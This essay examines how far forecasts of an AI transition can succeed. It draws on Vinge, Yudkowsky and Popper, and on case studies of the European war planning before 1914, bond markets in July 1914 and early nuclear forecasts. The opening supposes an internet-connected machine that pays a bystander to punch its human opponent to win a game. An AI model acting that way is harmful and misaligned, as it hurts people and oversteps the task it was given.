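In a simple enough domain, Vinge's Principle does not hold, which works to people's advantage. For example, anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect opponent. But Yudkowsky (2015) warns in *Cognitive uncontainability* that every game takes place inside the real world. A machine that could get onto the internet might pay a bystander to punch the human player, so its options would extend well beyond the nine squares.

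Unpredictable moves also don't prove intelligence. A program may surprise humans by searching among options they handle badly, even though it is less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things can be read this way. A forecaster who knows only that a system is surprising has no grounds for expecting it to succeed.

Prediction fails more seriously when people don't know the agent's goal. Suppose a superintelligence has one of four equally likely goals and is certain to achieve it. A forecaster gives each outcome a 25% chance, and learning that the agent is even more capable doesn't help her choose between them. Some intermediate steps may still be predictable, because agents with very different goals can all use energy, materials and information. She might predict that it will build power stations without knowing what it will use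 the power for.

Under Vingean uncertainty, knowing a smarter agent's goal lets us be confident only about the results it is trying to bring about. Yudkowsky asks what people in the eleventh century would have made of a sketch of an air conditioner. They would have understood the aim of cooling a house, and might have thought of running river water over the surfaces. They wouldn't have recognised the sketch as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. They also couldn't have predicted by-products of keeping cool this way, such as the electricity networks that air conditioners need and the large cities that people built in deserts once they had them. Most of what people want to know about the transition, such as wages, laws and how families live, could likewise be a by-product of somebody else's goal.

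When several capable agents compete, knowing all their goals may not be enough to predict the outcome. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, knowing that both programs are trying to win gives a forecaster no reason to favour one. Competition can also produce a result that no participant wanted. For example, two countries that each want security can both spend heavily on weapons and end up less safe.

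Forecasters then have to study the competition and the limits that apply to everyone in it. Bostrom's remark about economic rationality suggests this approach, and Hanson later based a book on it, *The Age of Em* (2016). Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, added physical and social limits. He argued that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money and get people and organisations to cooperate, so the world would change more gradually than Vinge expected. A forecaster can know about such limits without knowing what the agents are thinking. It is harder to predict how much the limits will slow change, since a smarter agent may find ways to need fewer experiments or less cooperation.

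### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history would be unpredictable even without anybody smarter than the forecaster, because people keep learning things. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
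3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of historical development that predicts history as physics predicts the movements of the planets.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), gives the example of a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the man has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so he invents it.

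Popper also argued, more formally, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict all its own future results, because it could finish the prediction only after the results had arrived. He extended this argument to societies of interacting predictors. On this view, a superintelligence might predict human discoveries very well but still couldn't predict all its own.

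The conclusion in step 3 is broader than the premises allow. If knowledge influences only some of history, only that part is unpredictable for this reason. Popper accepted this limit and said his argument did not rule out every social prediction. Economists, for example, can still make conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

The argument also allows forecasters to predict that someone will solve a problem, even when they can't predict the solution. Good, for example, predicted in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would design better ones. He speculated at length about how the first ultraintelligent machine might work, but declined to guess what principles such machines would devise for their successors. Forecasters can also predict the spread of existing knowledge. An invention may take decades to reach most of its users, and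 during that time its effects depend more on prices, habits and laws than on new discoveries.

A transition to transformative AI is hard to forecast this way. If AI systems do much of the research, new discoveries could affect wages and institutions sooner than past discoveries did, and people could predict less of the future from what they already know. The early stages should be easier to predict, because they will mostly use methods that somebody has already published or is testing.

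### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". In the legend, Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy that he will kill his father, and he later does so because he doesn't recognise his father. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, and it fails because they all withdraw their money.

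Other forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose that an accident has a 70% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that officials take more precautions as the published probability rises. If *p* is the published probability, the true probability might be:

$$f(p) = 0.7 - 0.6p$$

If a forecaster publishes 70%, the true probability becomes 28%. If she then publishes 28%, the officials relax and the true probability rises to about 53%. Only a forecast of about 44%, where *f(p)* equals *p*, stays correct after she publishes it.

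In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a figure exists under fairly general conditions, and Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts the same year. The main condition is that people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. If the officials do nothing when the published figure is below 50% and take every precaution when it is 50% or higher, the true probability might be 70% in the first case and 10% in the second, so no published figure would be correct. Even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing how people will respond, and nobody has seen how governments respond to an approaching superintelligence.

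This also makes forecasts harder to grade. If a forecaster publishes a 70% chance of an accident, officials act on it, and no accident happens, her Brier score on that question is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 she would have received for answering 50%. She gets the worse score even if her forecast prevented the accident.

Vinge's dates depended partly on Moore's law, a forecast that was partly self-fulfilling. Chip manufacturers used it as a target and published shared roadmaps so that suppliers would have the next generation of equipment ready in time. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a much worse example, in which two states run military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever gets there first wins permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take very large risks. He thought this could end in human extinction.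 The danger would come largely from both sides' belief about the transition, whether or not it was true.

Detailed forecasts probably influence the events they predict more than general ones do. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive some day gives people little to act on. If a forecaster names the company that will lead, rivals can copy it, investors can fund it and regulators can watch it more closely.

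### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose that a forecaster makes 20 detailed predictions about the transition. Each has an 80% chance of being right, and they are independent. The chance that all 20 are right, and the number she should expect to get right, are:

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 0.8 = 16$$

A forecaster who makes 20 independent predictions, each 80% likely to be right, has a 1.2% chance of getting them all right and an 84% chance of getting between 14 and 18 right. Someone who asks whether every detail came true will almost certainly call the forecast a failure, while someone who counts the correct details will probably find it quite good. The count is more useful for most planning, since few plans need every detail to hold, but it can mislead if one of the wrong details is the one on which the rest of the plan depends.

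Real details are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the forecaster has understood the general situation, and that each detail has a 95% chance of being right if she has and a 65% chance if she hasn't. The average is still 80%, so she should expect to get 16 of the 20 details right, but she is much more likely to get nearly all of them right, or unusually few, than if the details were independent. If the details are perfectly linked, she will get either all of them right or all of them wrong.

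| How the 20 details are related | Expected number right | Chance that all are right | Chance that 11 or fewer are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 1.2% | 1% |
| Dependent on one shared assumption | 16 | 18% | 12% |
| All right or all wrong together | 16 | 80% | 20% |

Correlation can also make a forecast less likely to be right in every detail than if the details were independent. This happens when one detail tends to be wrong if another is right. For example, a forecast that two rival companies will each control most of the market can't be entirely right, however plausible each half is.

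The predictions in a forecast of the transition are likely to share an assumption about the speed of takeoff. A forecaster who expects a soft takeoff may predict gradual changes in employment, new laws and several competing companies. A hard takeoff could make all of these predictions wrong. Twenty such predictions are therefore a much weaker test of a forecaster than twenty independent ones, and a forecaster who gets nineteen of them right may have shown mainly that she guessed the speed correctly.

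## The European war that general staffs planned for before 1914

Before 1914, Europe's general staffs, the officers who planned their countries' wars in peacetime, also based many detailed predictions on one assumption about how quickly a war would be decided. Most of their plans relied on great battles in the first weeks to settle a war between the major powers. They and the public had decades to think about such a war.

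In 1871, just after the German states defeated France, the British army officer George Chesney published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story in which a German-speaking army lands in England and conquers it after winning one battle. Writers in several countries imitated it for the next four decades. Saki's *When William Came* (1913) shows London under German occupation, and Ferguson (2008), in *Learning from History?*, mentions the novel's Berlin-style cafeterias on a Regent Street renamed "Regentstrasse".

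Not everybody expected the war. The journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that finance had tied the great powers too closely for war between them to make economic sense. Henry Noel Brailsford, who helped investigate the Balkan wars of 1912–13 and had written a book attacking the arms industry, believed that the six great powers would never fight each other again.

Germany had to plan for a war on two fronts because it lay between France and Russia, which had been allies since 1894. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the start of 1906, and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, wanted to send most of the army west through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks. The troops would then go east by rail to fight the Russians, who would take longer to assemble. The historian Terence Zuber disputes whether Schlieffen's memorandum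 on the attack was ever a working war plan, but in August 1914 Germany did send most of its army west and invade through Belgium.

Plan XVII, which the French army adopted in 1913, set out how to assemble troops near the eastern frontier. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, meant to attack from there as soon as he could, and many of his officers believed that determined attackers would beat defenders. Russia had promised to attack Germany about fifteen days after mobilising, so that Germany would have to fight on two fronts.

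The general staffs' plans depended on railways. To move more than a million men in about two weeks, planners gave every unit a train, a loading point and a departure time, and they revised the timetables each year. If an army changed direction halfway through the move, its men could end up in one place and its guns, horses and food in another.

Britain and Germany also competed at sea. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain responded in 1906 with HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outgunned all earlier ones. Both countries then built many similar ships, and many naval officers expected a decisive fleet battle. The main fleets met only once, at Jutland in 1916, and neither destroyed the other. Submarines mattered more than the battle fleets. *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos* (Ferguson, 2020) reports that German naval action sank nearly thirteen million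 tons of shipping, most of it by U-boat.

### How Ivan Bloch derived the trenches

The best forecast of the fighting on land came from a civilian, Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway president who spent about a decade on a six-volume study of future war. The study was published in Russian in the late 1890s, and its last volume appeared in English in 1899 as *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations*. The English volume opens with a conversation in which Bloch explains to the journalist W. T. Stead how he reached his conclusions.

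He began with the rifle. In 1870, soldiers had to aim high to hit a distant target, so the bullet was dangerous only where it came down. Bullets from the new magazine rifles flew almost flat, about five feet above the ground, and could hit anyone standing in their path for a thousand yards or more. Soldiers could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and because the new powder was smokeless, smoke no longer gave away their position. Artillery had improved even more. An ordinary shell had burst into at most thirty pieces in 1870 and now burst into 240.

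Bloch also cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards of open ground, leaving 64 to fight the defenders. By another estimate, attackers needed to outnumber defenders by at least eight to one, which armies of similar size could not manage along a whole front. Outflanking the defenders would not help much either, because a small company with magazine rifles could hold out until reinforcements came.

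Bloch predicted "a great war of entrenchments" in which soldiers would need the spade as much as the rifle. A belt of ground about a thousand paces wide, which nobody could cross alive, would separate the armies. Generals would attack at first, thinking the old conditions still held, and there would be terrible slaughter followed by a stalemate.

Bloch expected a stalemate, so he calculated what it would cost to maintain the armies while it lasted. He estimated that a war of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia would put about ten million men under arms. At eight shillings a day each, their upkeep would cost about £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year. By his estimate, all of Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost only £1.25 billion.

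Bloch also expected mobilisation to take men from the farms just when governments needed more food. With only its own wheat, Germany would have been without bread for 102 days in 1895. Armies would take over the railways, prices would soar, and the industrial cities, which grew no food and had the most socialists, would suffer first. Bloch thought famine would end the war and that the social order might not survive it.

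Much of this happened. By the end of 1914, trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea, and they moved very little for the next three years. Hunger weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, and revolutions overthrew both governments as well as Russia's. During the war, *Science and the Great War* cited Bloch's book when suggesting that economic pressure might have to decide the war if fighting could not.

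### Bloch's mistakes, and the soldiers who read him

Bloch's largest mistake was to think that states couldn't keep a war between great powers going for long. He called such a war "impossible", meaning that nobody could win one without national suicide. But governments borrowed, printed money, rationed food and brought women into the factories, and the war went on for more than four years. It also ended with a military decision, whereas Bloch had thought it more likely that both sides would claim victory. In 1918, the Allies broke the deadlock with better artillery methods, tanks, aircraft and fresh American troops.

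Bloch also believed that Russia could stand a long war better than any other country, because it exported four million tons of grain a year and war would keep that food at home. But Russia was the first great power to collapse, in 1917, after bread shortages in its capital, Petrograd. The country still had grain, but not enough reached the cities. Bloch had warned that wartime railways would struggle to carry food even within Russia, but he gave this danger too little weight.

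Stead was closer to right than Bloch about ammunition. He suspected that armies firing so fast would run out, but Bloch answered that "ammunition will not give out." By 1915, all the main armies had run short of shells.

At Bloch's request, the tsar had a council of military experts examine the book, and they recommended it for all staff officers. By Bloch's account, they disagreed strongly with him only about the bayonet, which he considered obsolete. General Dragomiroff, a veteran, still thought the bayonet would decide battles. In London, The Spectator saw no reason in November 1899 to doubt the book's figures for the rifle. Bloch complained that officers accepted his facts but rejected his conclusion.

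The general staffs had some reason to reject the claim that war had become impossible, since their job was to prepare for one. Schlieffen argued in 1909 that modern economies could not survive a long war, and if such a war meant bankruptcy and revolution, it made sense to try to win before either happened. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japanese infantry had captured Russian trenches with very heavy casualties, and many European officers concluded that brave troops could still attack successfully.

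The army also resisted economic planning for war. Bloch told Stead that the French minister Burdeau had once appointed economists to work out how France would feed its people during a war, but that the government suspended the inquiry after the military authorities objected.

### Did the officers believe in a short war?

Historians long wrote that nearly everybody in 1914 suffered from a "short-war illusion". Förster (1995) treats this as a myth in the subtitle of *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*. Herwig (2002) argues in *Germany and the short-war illusion* that senior German officers privately feared a long war.

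Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the victory over France, told the German parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty. The younger Moltke warned Emperor Wilhelm II, around the time he was being considered for chief of the general staff, that a war with France would be long and would exhaust Germany even if it won. Schlieffen had intended to march through part of the Netherlands as well as Belgium, but Moltke later dropped the Dutch route so that Germany could import goods through neutral Dutch ports during a long war.

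The German army's other preparations suited a short war. It went to war with too few shells, and the government had no serious plan for feeding civilians through several years of blockade. *War Without Policy*, a thesis on the army, cites scholarship that finds a German preference for short wars won by battles of annihilation. It adds that officers resisted political direction, which made military and economic plans harder to coordinate. History News Network's *The Short War Illusion* describes a wider assumption, dating back at least to the early nineteenth century, that a decisive battle ends a war quickly.

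These findings are compatible. Officers could fear a long war and still plan for a short one, because they thought Germany could win only a short one. Herwig's argument should change how historians describe the officers' beliefs more than how they describe the plans, since the officers' private doubts did little to increase the supply of shells.

Ferguson thinks the illusion of a short war was more common among financiers than among soldiers. In August 1914, the economist John Maynard Keynes was "quite certain" that the war couldn't last more than a year. In November, the French finance minister, Ribot, still expected it to end by July 1915.

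### What investors expected

Government bond prices also show what financiers expected before the war, because investors pay less for bonds when they become nervous. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, used prices and editorials from the financial press to study London, then the world's biggest financial market. Political events appeared to move bond prices there much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

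The Economist had warned investors what a war could do to them. An 1885 article, quoted in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005), predicted heavy government borrowing, a drain of gold from London, likely trouble on the Paris and Berlin stock exchanges, and bankruptcy for Russia, "possibly accompanied by revolution."

On 28 June 1914, the Bosnian Serb Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The weekly yields that Ferguson took from The Economist show how slowly investors reacted:

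| Government bonds | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |

Three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, British bond prices were slightly higher than before it, and only Austrian bonds had clearly fallen. On 22 July, Lord Rothschild, one of the best-informed bankers in London, expected Serbia to back down and Russia to stay quiet. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum the next day, and *Saving the City*, in the London Review of Books, identifies this as the trigger for a worldwide rush to turn investments into cash. London's stock exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January.

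Some people sold earlier. Prices in Vienna began to fall on 13 July, and the Hamburg banker Max Warburg started reducing his commitments straight after the murder. Ferguson links the early alarm in Hamburg to official hints, such as Wilhelm's request on 18 July that a local shipping magnate be told of a possible mobilisation.

Bond prices could respond to the threat of war when investors saw one. In the 1930s, German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler took office, more than six years before the fighting. The calm of 1914 is therefore good evidence that most investors didn't expect a general war that summer, although prices alone can't give the probability they had in mind (a difficulty for anyone who reads expectations about AI from markets today). Roughly, if nothing else moves the price:

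$$\text{fall in price} \approx \text{rise in the chance of war} \times \text{loss if war comes}$$

German bond yields rose from 3.90% to 4.11% between 26 June and 31 July 1914, so bond prices fell by about 5%. Bloch expected a war to cut the value of securities by 25% to 50%. If investors expected a 25% loss, the fall implies that they raised their estimate of the probability of war by about 20 percentage points. If they expected a short war and a 10% loss, it implies a rise of about 50 points. A small fall can therefore mean either that investors thought war unlikely or that they expected it to reduce bond prices only slightly.

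Ferguson concludes that the war wasn't highly probable beforehand, and that most traditional explanations of it are therefore "fatally flawed". This goes too far, because well-informed investors can be wrong. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that better economic fundamentals explain an important part of the fall in poorer countries' borrowing costs before 1914, but leave another important part unexplained. Investors' overconfidence may account for some of the rest.

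A war can also be likely over a decade but unlikely in any one month, so Europeans before 1914 could reasonably expect a great war in their lifetimes and still be astonished when it began. Between 1905 and 1913, Europe went through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and another over the Balkan wars, all without a general war. Suppose that each of these four crises, and the one in July 1914, had a 10% chance of causing a general war. The chance that at least one of the five would cause it is 41%, yet an investor who sold in every crisis would usually have regretted it.

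Investors also had little idea what the war would do to their money. By December 1914, Russian bonds had lost only about 9%, while Austrian bonds had lost 23%. In February 1918, the new Bolshevik government stopped paying Russia's debts, and the bonds eventually became almost worthless. A British investor who bought leading American shares on the eve of the war would have gained an average of 47% after inflation by 1923. Ferguson found little sign that many Londoners did so, and in July 1914 Europeans were selling American shares to bring cash home.

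### The choices left in July 1914

Different people had foreseen most features of the war. Bloch predicted the trenches, and The Economist predicted the financial panic. In February 1914, the former Russian interior minister Pyotr Durnovo warned the tsar that defeat by Germany would bring social revolution. H. G. Wells had imagined armoured fighting machines in 1903, and in July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in which submarines starve Britain into surrender. But no known forecast combined these developments, or predicted that the war would destroy four dynasties and leave the United States as Europe's creditor. A reader in 1914 also had no reliable way to tell these forecasts from the many that turned out wrong.

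Governments had detailed plans for a different war, and those plans limited their options in the crisis. Russia first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary. Its generals objected that a partial mobilisation would upset the timetable for a general one, which Russia would need if Germany joined in. The tsar ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it, and ordered it again on 30 July.

Germany's plan left diplomats even less time. Its armies had to capture the Belgian fortress city of Liège in the first days of a war because they needed its railways and the narrow passage into Belgium. Moltke had made that passage narrower by deciding to spare the Netherlands as a precaution against a long war, which further reduced the time for diplomacy. The plan also turned a quarrel over Serbia into an attack on France, and the invasion of Belgium helped bring Britain into the war.

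Leaders also had reasons to want the war sooner, so timetables don't explain everything. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on July 1914, the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg points to parallels in how German, Russian and French leaders thought about preventive war, or fighting now for fear of being weaker later.

On 1 August, Wilhelm received a mistaken report that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. The staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment in 1913, and Moltke replied that nobody could improvise one for so many men. After the war, General Hermann von Staabs, a railway expert on the general staff, published a book arguing that the railways could have done it.

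## Early forecasts of a world with nuclear weapons

H. G. Wells, who had imagined armoured fighting machines in 1903, wrote about atomic war while Europe was still at peace. In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) has a chemist release the energy of the atom in 1933 and the great powers bomb each other's capitals in 1956.

Wells drew his physics from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. A professor in the novel tells his audience that 14 ounces of uranium contain at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting every atom would release about seven times as much, so this was a good guess for 1913. Wells also came close on the dates. In the novel, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933, and it comes into practical use twenty years later. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release such energy in 1933, and a Soviet reactor began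 supplying electricity to a power grid in 1954. Szilard had read the novel, and later said that this was why he kept his patent secret.

Wells got most details of the bomb wrong. His bomb is a black sphere two feet across, and an airman bites a stud on it to let in air before throwing it from his aeroplane. It then explodes continuously, releasing half its energy in 17 days. At that rate, it would release less than 0.2% in the first hour, whereas a real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells did foresee that the bombs would leave radioactive material behind.

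Wells was also wrong about the politics. According to the University of Illinois Library's *The World Set Free*, nations in the story give way to a world government rather than risk using the bombs again. In reality, separate sovereign states have survived more than eighty years of atomic bombs. Wells admitted in 1921 that the story's misses "far outnumber the hits", but he still maintained that such states could not survive modern science.

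### The physicists' forecast of June 1945

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists, including Szilard, signed a secret report for the government. They worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) used forecasts of the world that would follow to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

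The Franck Report predicted that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. According to the report, physicists everywhere already knew the basic facts, and the Russians had understood by 1940 what those facts implied. The report also argued that the United States could not corner the supply of uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits.

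This forecast did very well. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge of a crash programme. Talks on international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The guess about drawing even was half right, since the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, but the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads in 1955. The forecast's accuracy was also partly luck, because it did not account for Soviet spies, who obtained the design of an American bomb.

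The Franck Report greatly underestimated the power of future bombs. It predicted that "ten years hence" a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test, five weeks later, was already that powerful, and in March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 750 times as powerful. The Chicago scientists who wrote the report worked apart from the bomb designers at Los Alamos, which may explain why they did not foresee the power of the first test.

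The committee also doubted that fear of retaliation would keep the country safe. An enemy who expected to lose a long race would be tempted to strike early, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities. The only apparent protection was to scatter industry and people. The scientists calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so no area of that size should contain enough of the nation's industry and population to be worth attacking.

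They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and Americans never did it. The government relied on retaliation instead, and both superpowers eventually put missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack could not reliably destroy. The committee had dismissed the policy that governments later adopted, but it's harder to say that it misjudged the danger, since a dangerous policy can go a long time without failing.

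### Dating the Soviet bomb

American intelligence analysts did much worse than the physicists. According to a history by the CIA, by July 1948 they put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. They last repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Their "most probable" date was nearly four years too late. The analysts had considered and ruled out a bomb in August 1949, so a grader would have to give them close to the worst possible score.

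The forecasters had some evidence about the Soviet project. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, reports that lack of progress had "seriously disturbed" the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. It raises the estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, and with it the number of bombs expected, but keeps mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. A 1949 estimate published by the National Security Archive mentions signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. It warns that the signs might have been misread, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

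The Chicago scientists had no such intelligence, but they knew that the first stage of their own work had taken about three years, and that other countries would know that a bomb was possible. That knowledge was a better guide than fragments of information about mines and officials' moods. Another reason for the CIA's error, according to the National Security Archive, is that its analysts were so preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general that they gave the nuclear question little attention. The CIA attached many caveats to its forecasts, and called attempts to estimate Soviet production ten years ahead "at best educated guesswork", but the caveats were of little help because every date it gave was too late. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953, nine months after the first American one, was another shock.

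Although the official forecast was wrong, some officials had prepared for a surprise. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a system for detecting foreign tests so that the country would not suffer an "atomic Pearl Harbor". A preliminary network was running by the spring of 1949, and that September an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet explosion.

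### Electricity too cheap to meter

Strauss was less careful when he predicted the benefits of atomic energy. In 1954, as chairman of the commission, he told a meeting of science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. In the same passage, he predicted the end of great regional famines, safe and very fast travel, and a much longer human lifespan. He extrapolated from how much scientists had achieved in the fifteen years since they discovered nuclear fission.

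Strauss's defenders have claimed that he meant fusion, the process that powers the sun, on which the commission had a secret programme. The historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejects this in *Too Cheap to Meter*, having found no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He answered that such a day might be close at hand and that he hoped to live to see it. He died in 1974. Households still pay for metered electricity, and nuclear power supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

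People in the electricity business saw the mistake immediately. The president of the Cleveland utility called the idea "a myth", because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were 20% of the bill, free fuel would cut the bill by only 20%, because customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. The *New York Times* science reporter William Laurence made a similar error, expecting fuel so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete. Both forecasters assumed that electricity would be cheap because a little uranium contains a huge amount of energy.

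Strauss's other predictions had mixed results. Jet travel did become fast and safe. But one of the worst famines in history began in China in 1959, and American life expectancy has risen by only about nine years since he spoke.

### Too many bombs, and one certain to go off

By 1960, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. That year, the English novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow gave an address to scientists titled *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He predicted that if the powers did not agree to stop testing, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most. Within ten years at most, he said, some of those bombs would be going off.

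Snow called it a certainty that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". He thought a dozen or more states could arm themselves in about six years, because plutonium was fairly easy to make. The economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find the warning extravagant.

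China tested a bomb in 1964, within Snow's deadline, but several other states did not follow by 1966. No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since he spoke. His forecast is hard to grade because it was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against testing. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the arms race that Snow feared did not slow, so it seems fair to judge his forecast mostly wrong.

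A small risk becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough and it doesn't shrink. Snow overlooked the chance that governments would reduce the risk from each bomb. According to Schelling, Americans discovered in 1961 that warheads need exceptionally secure custody. Engineers then added locks and better safety devices. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives inside some of the weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

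In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, John F. Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless negotiators succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought it possible that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. He also thought a country might need only 10 or 15 tests to get a weapon two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

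At most seven countries had nuclear weapons by 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them, and India, which tested a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The usual count today is nine, as Pakistan and North Korea have since joined. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Snow's reasoning suggests where such forecasts went wrong. He argued that because a dozen states could build the bomb, several would. Sweden, West Germany and Japan all had the scientists and the money, but none of them built it. A state's ability was fairly easy to estimate, but whether its government would want the bomb depended on its allies, rivals and voters.

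### Which kinds of forecast did best

| Kind | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Wells: atomic bombs that leave lasting radioactivity | Right, though his bombs explode far too slowly |
| Physical | Franck and colleagues: 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years | Five weeks |
| Strategic | Franck and colleagues: an arms race without an agreement, rivals three or four years behind | Right, to within weeks |
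| Strategic | CIA: Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Strategic | Snow: explosions within ten years without a test agreement | None, with a partial agreement |
| Strategic | Kennedy: perhaps 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 if talks failed | Seven at most, with a partial agreement |
| Economic | Strauss, in the NRC history: electricity too cheap to meter | Wrong |
| Economic | Wells: atomic energy dominates all other sources | Wrong |
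| Social | Wells: world government after atomic war | No atomic war on that scale, and no world government |
| Social | Franck and colleagues: scattering the cities is the only apparent protection | Cities stayed, and governments relied on retaliation |

The physical forecasts were right about what was possible, but the physicists' figures were far too low. The strategic forecasts were good at predicting what a determined rival could build, but not what many governments would choose to do. The economic forecasts were the worst. Ten forecasts can't establish a rule, especially since people remember Snow and Strauss partly because they were so wrong, but knowing a lot of physics clearly gave forecasters little advantage in predicting electricity prices.

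### Why nobody has used the weapons again

Isegoria's *This taboo is an asset to be treasured* quotes a 2008 passage in which Schelling called the absence of nuclear war after Nagasaki a development that "no one I have known could have imagined". He explained it differently depending on whether the other side had nuclear weapons.

The prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war with each other look unwise to the United States and the Soviet Union in all but the worst military emergency, and no such emergency arose. But retaliation can't explain why nuclear states didn't use their weapons against enemies who had no bomb. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it was losing.

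Schelling attributed this restraint to a convention that nuclear weapons are different from all others, whatever their size. By about 1960, the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the distinction came to depend on everyone expecting everyone else to respect it, rather than on destructive power. Both sides could recognise "none" as a limit without negotiating, but if armies used even one small nuclear weapon, there would be no obvious place to stop.

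Some American leaders did not want this convention. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the government must somehow remove the taboo, and soon afterwards President Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as just as available for use as other munitions. In 1955, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thought these statements were more exhortation than fact. By 1964, President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, and each further year made it a graver step to use them again.

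The convention even affected energy policy. In the 1970s, some people proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny hydrogen bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw experts reject the idea without argument because they wanted all nuclear explosions to remain unacceptable. This objection would have been very hard to predict from the engineering alone.

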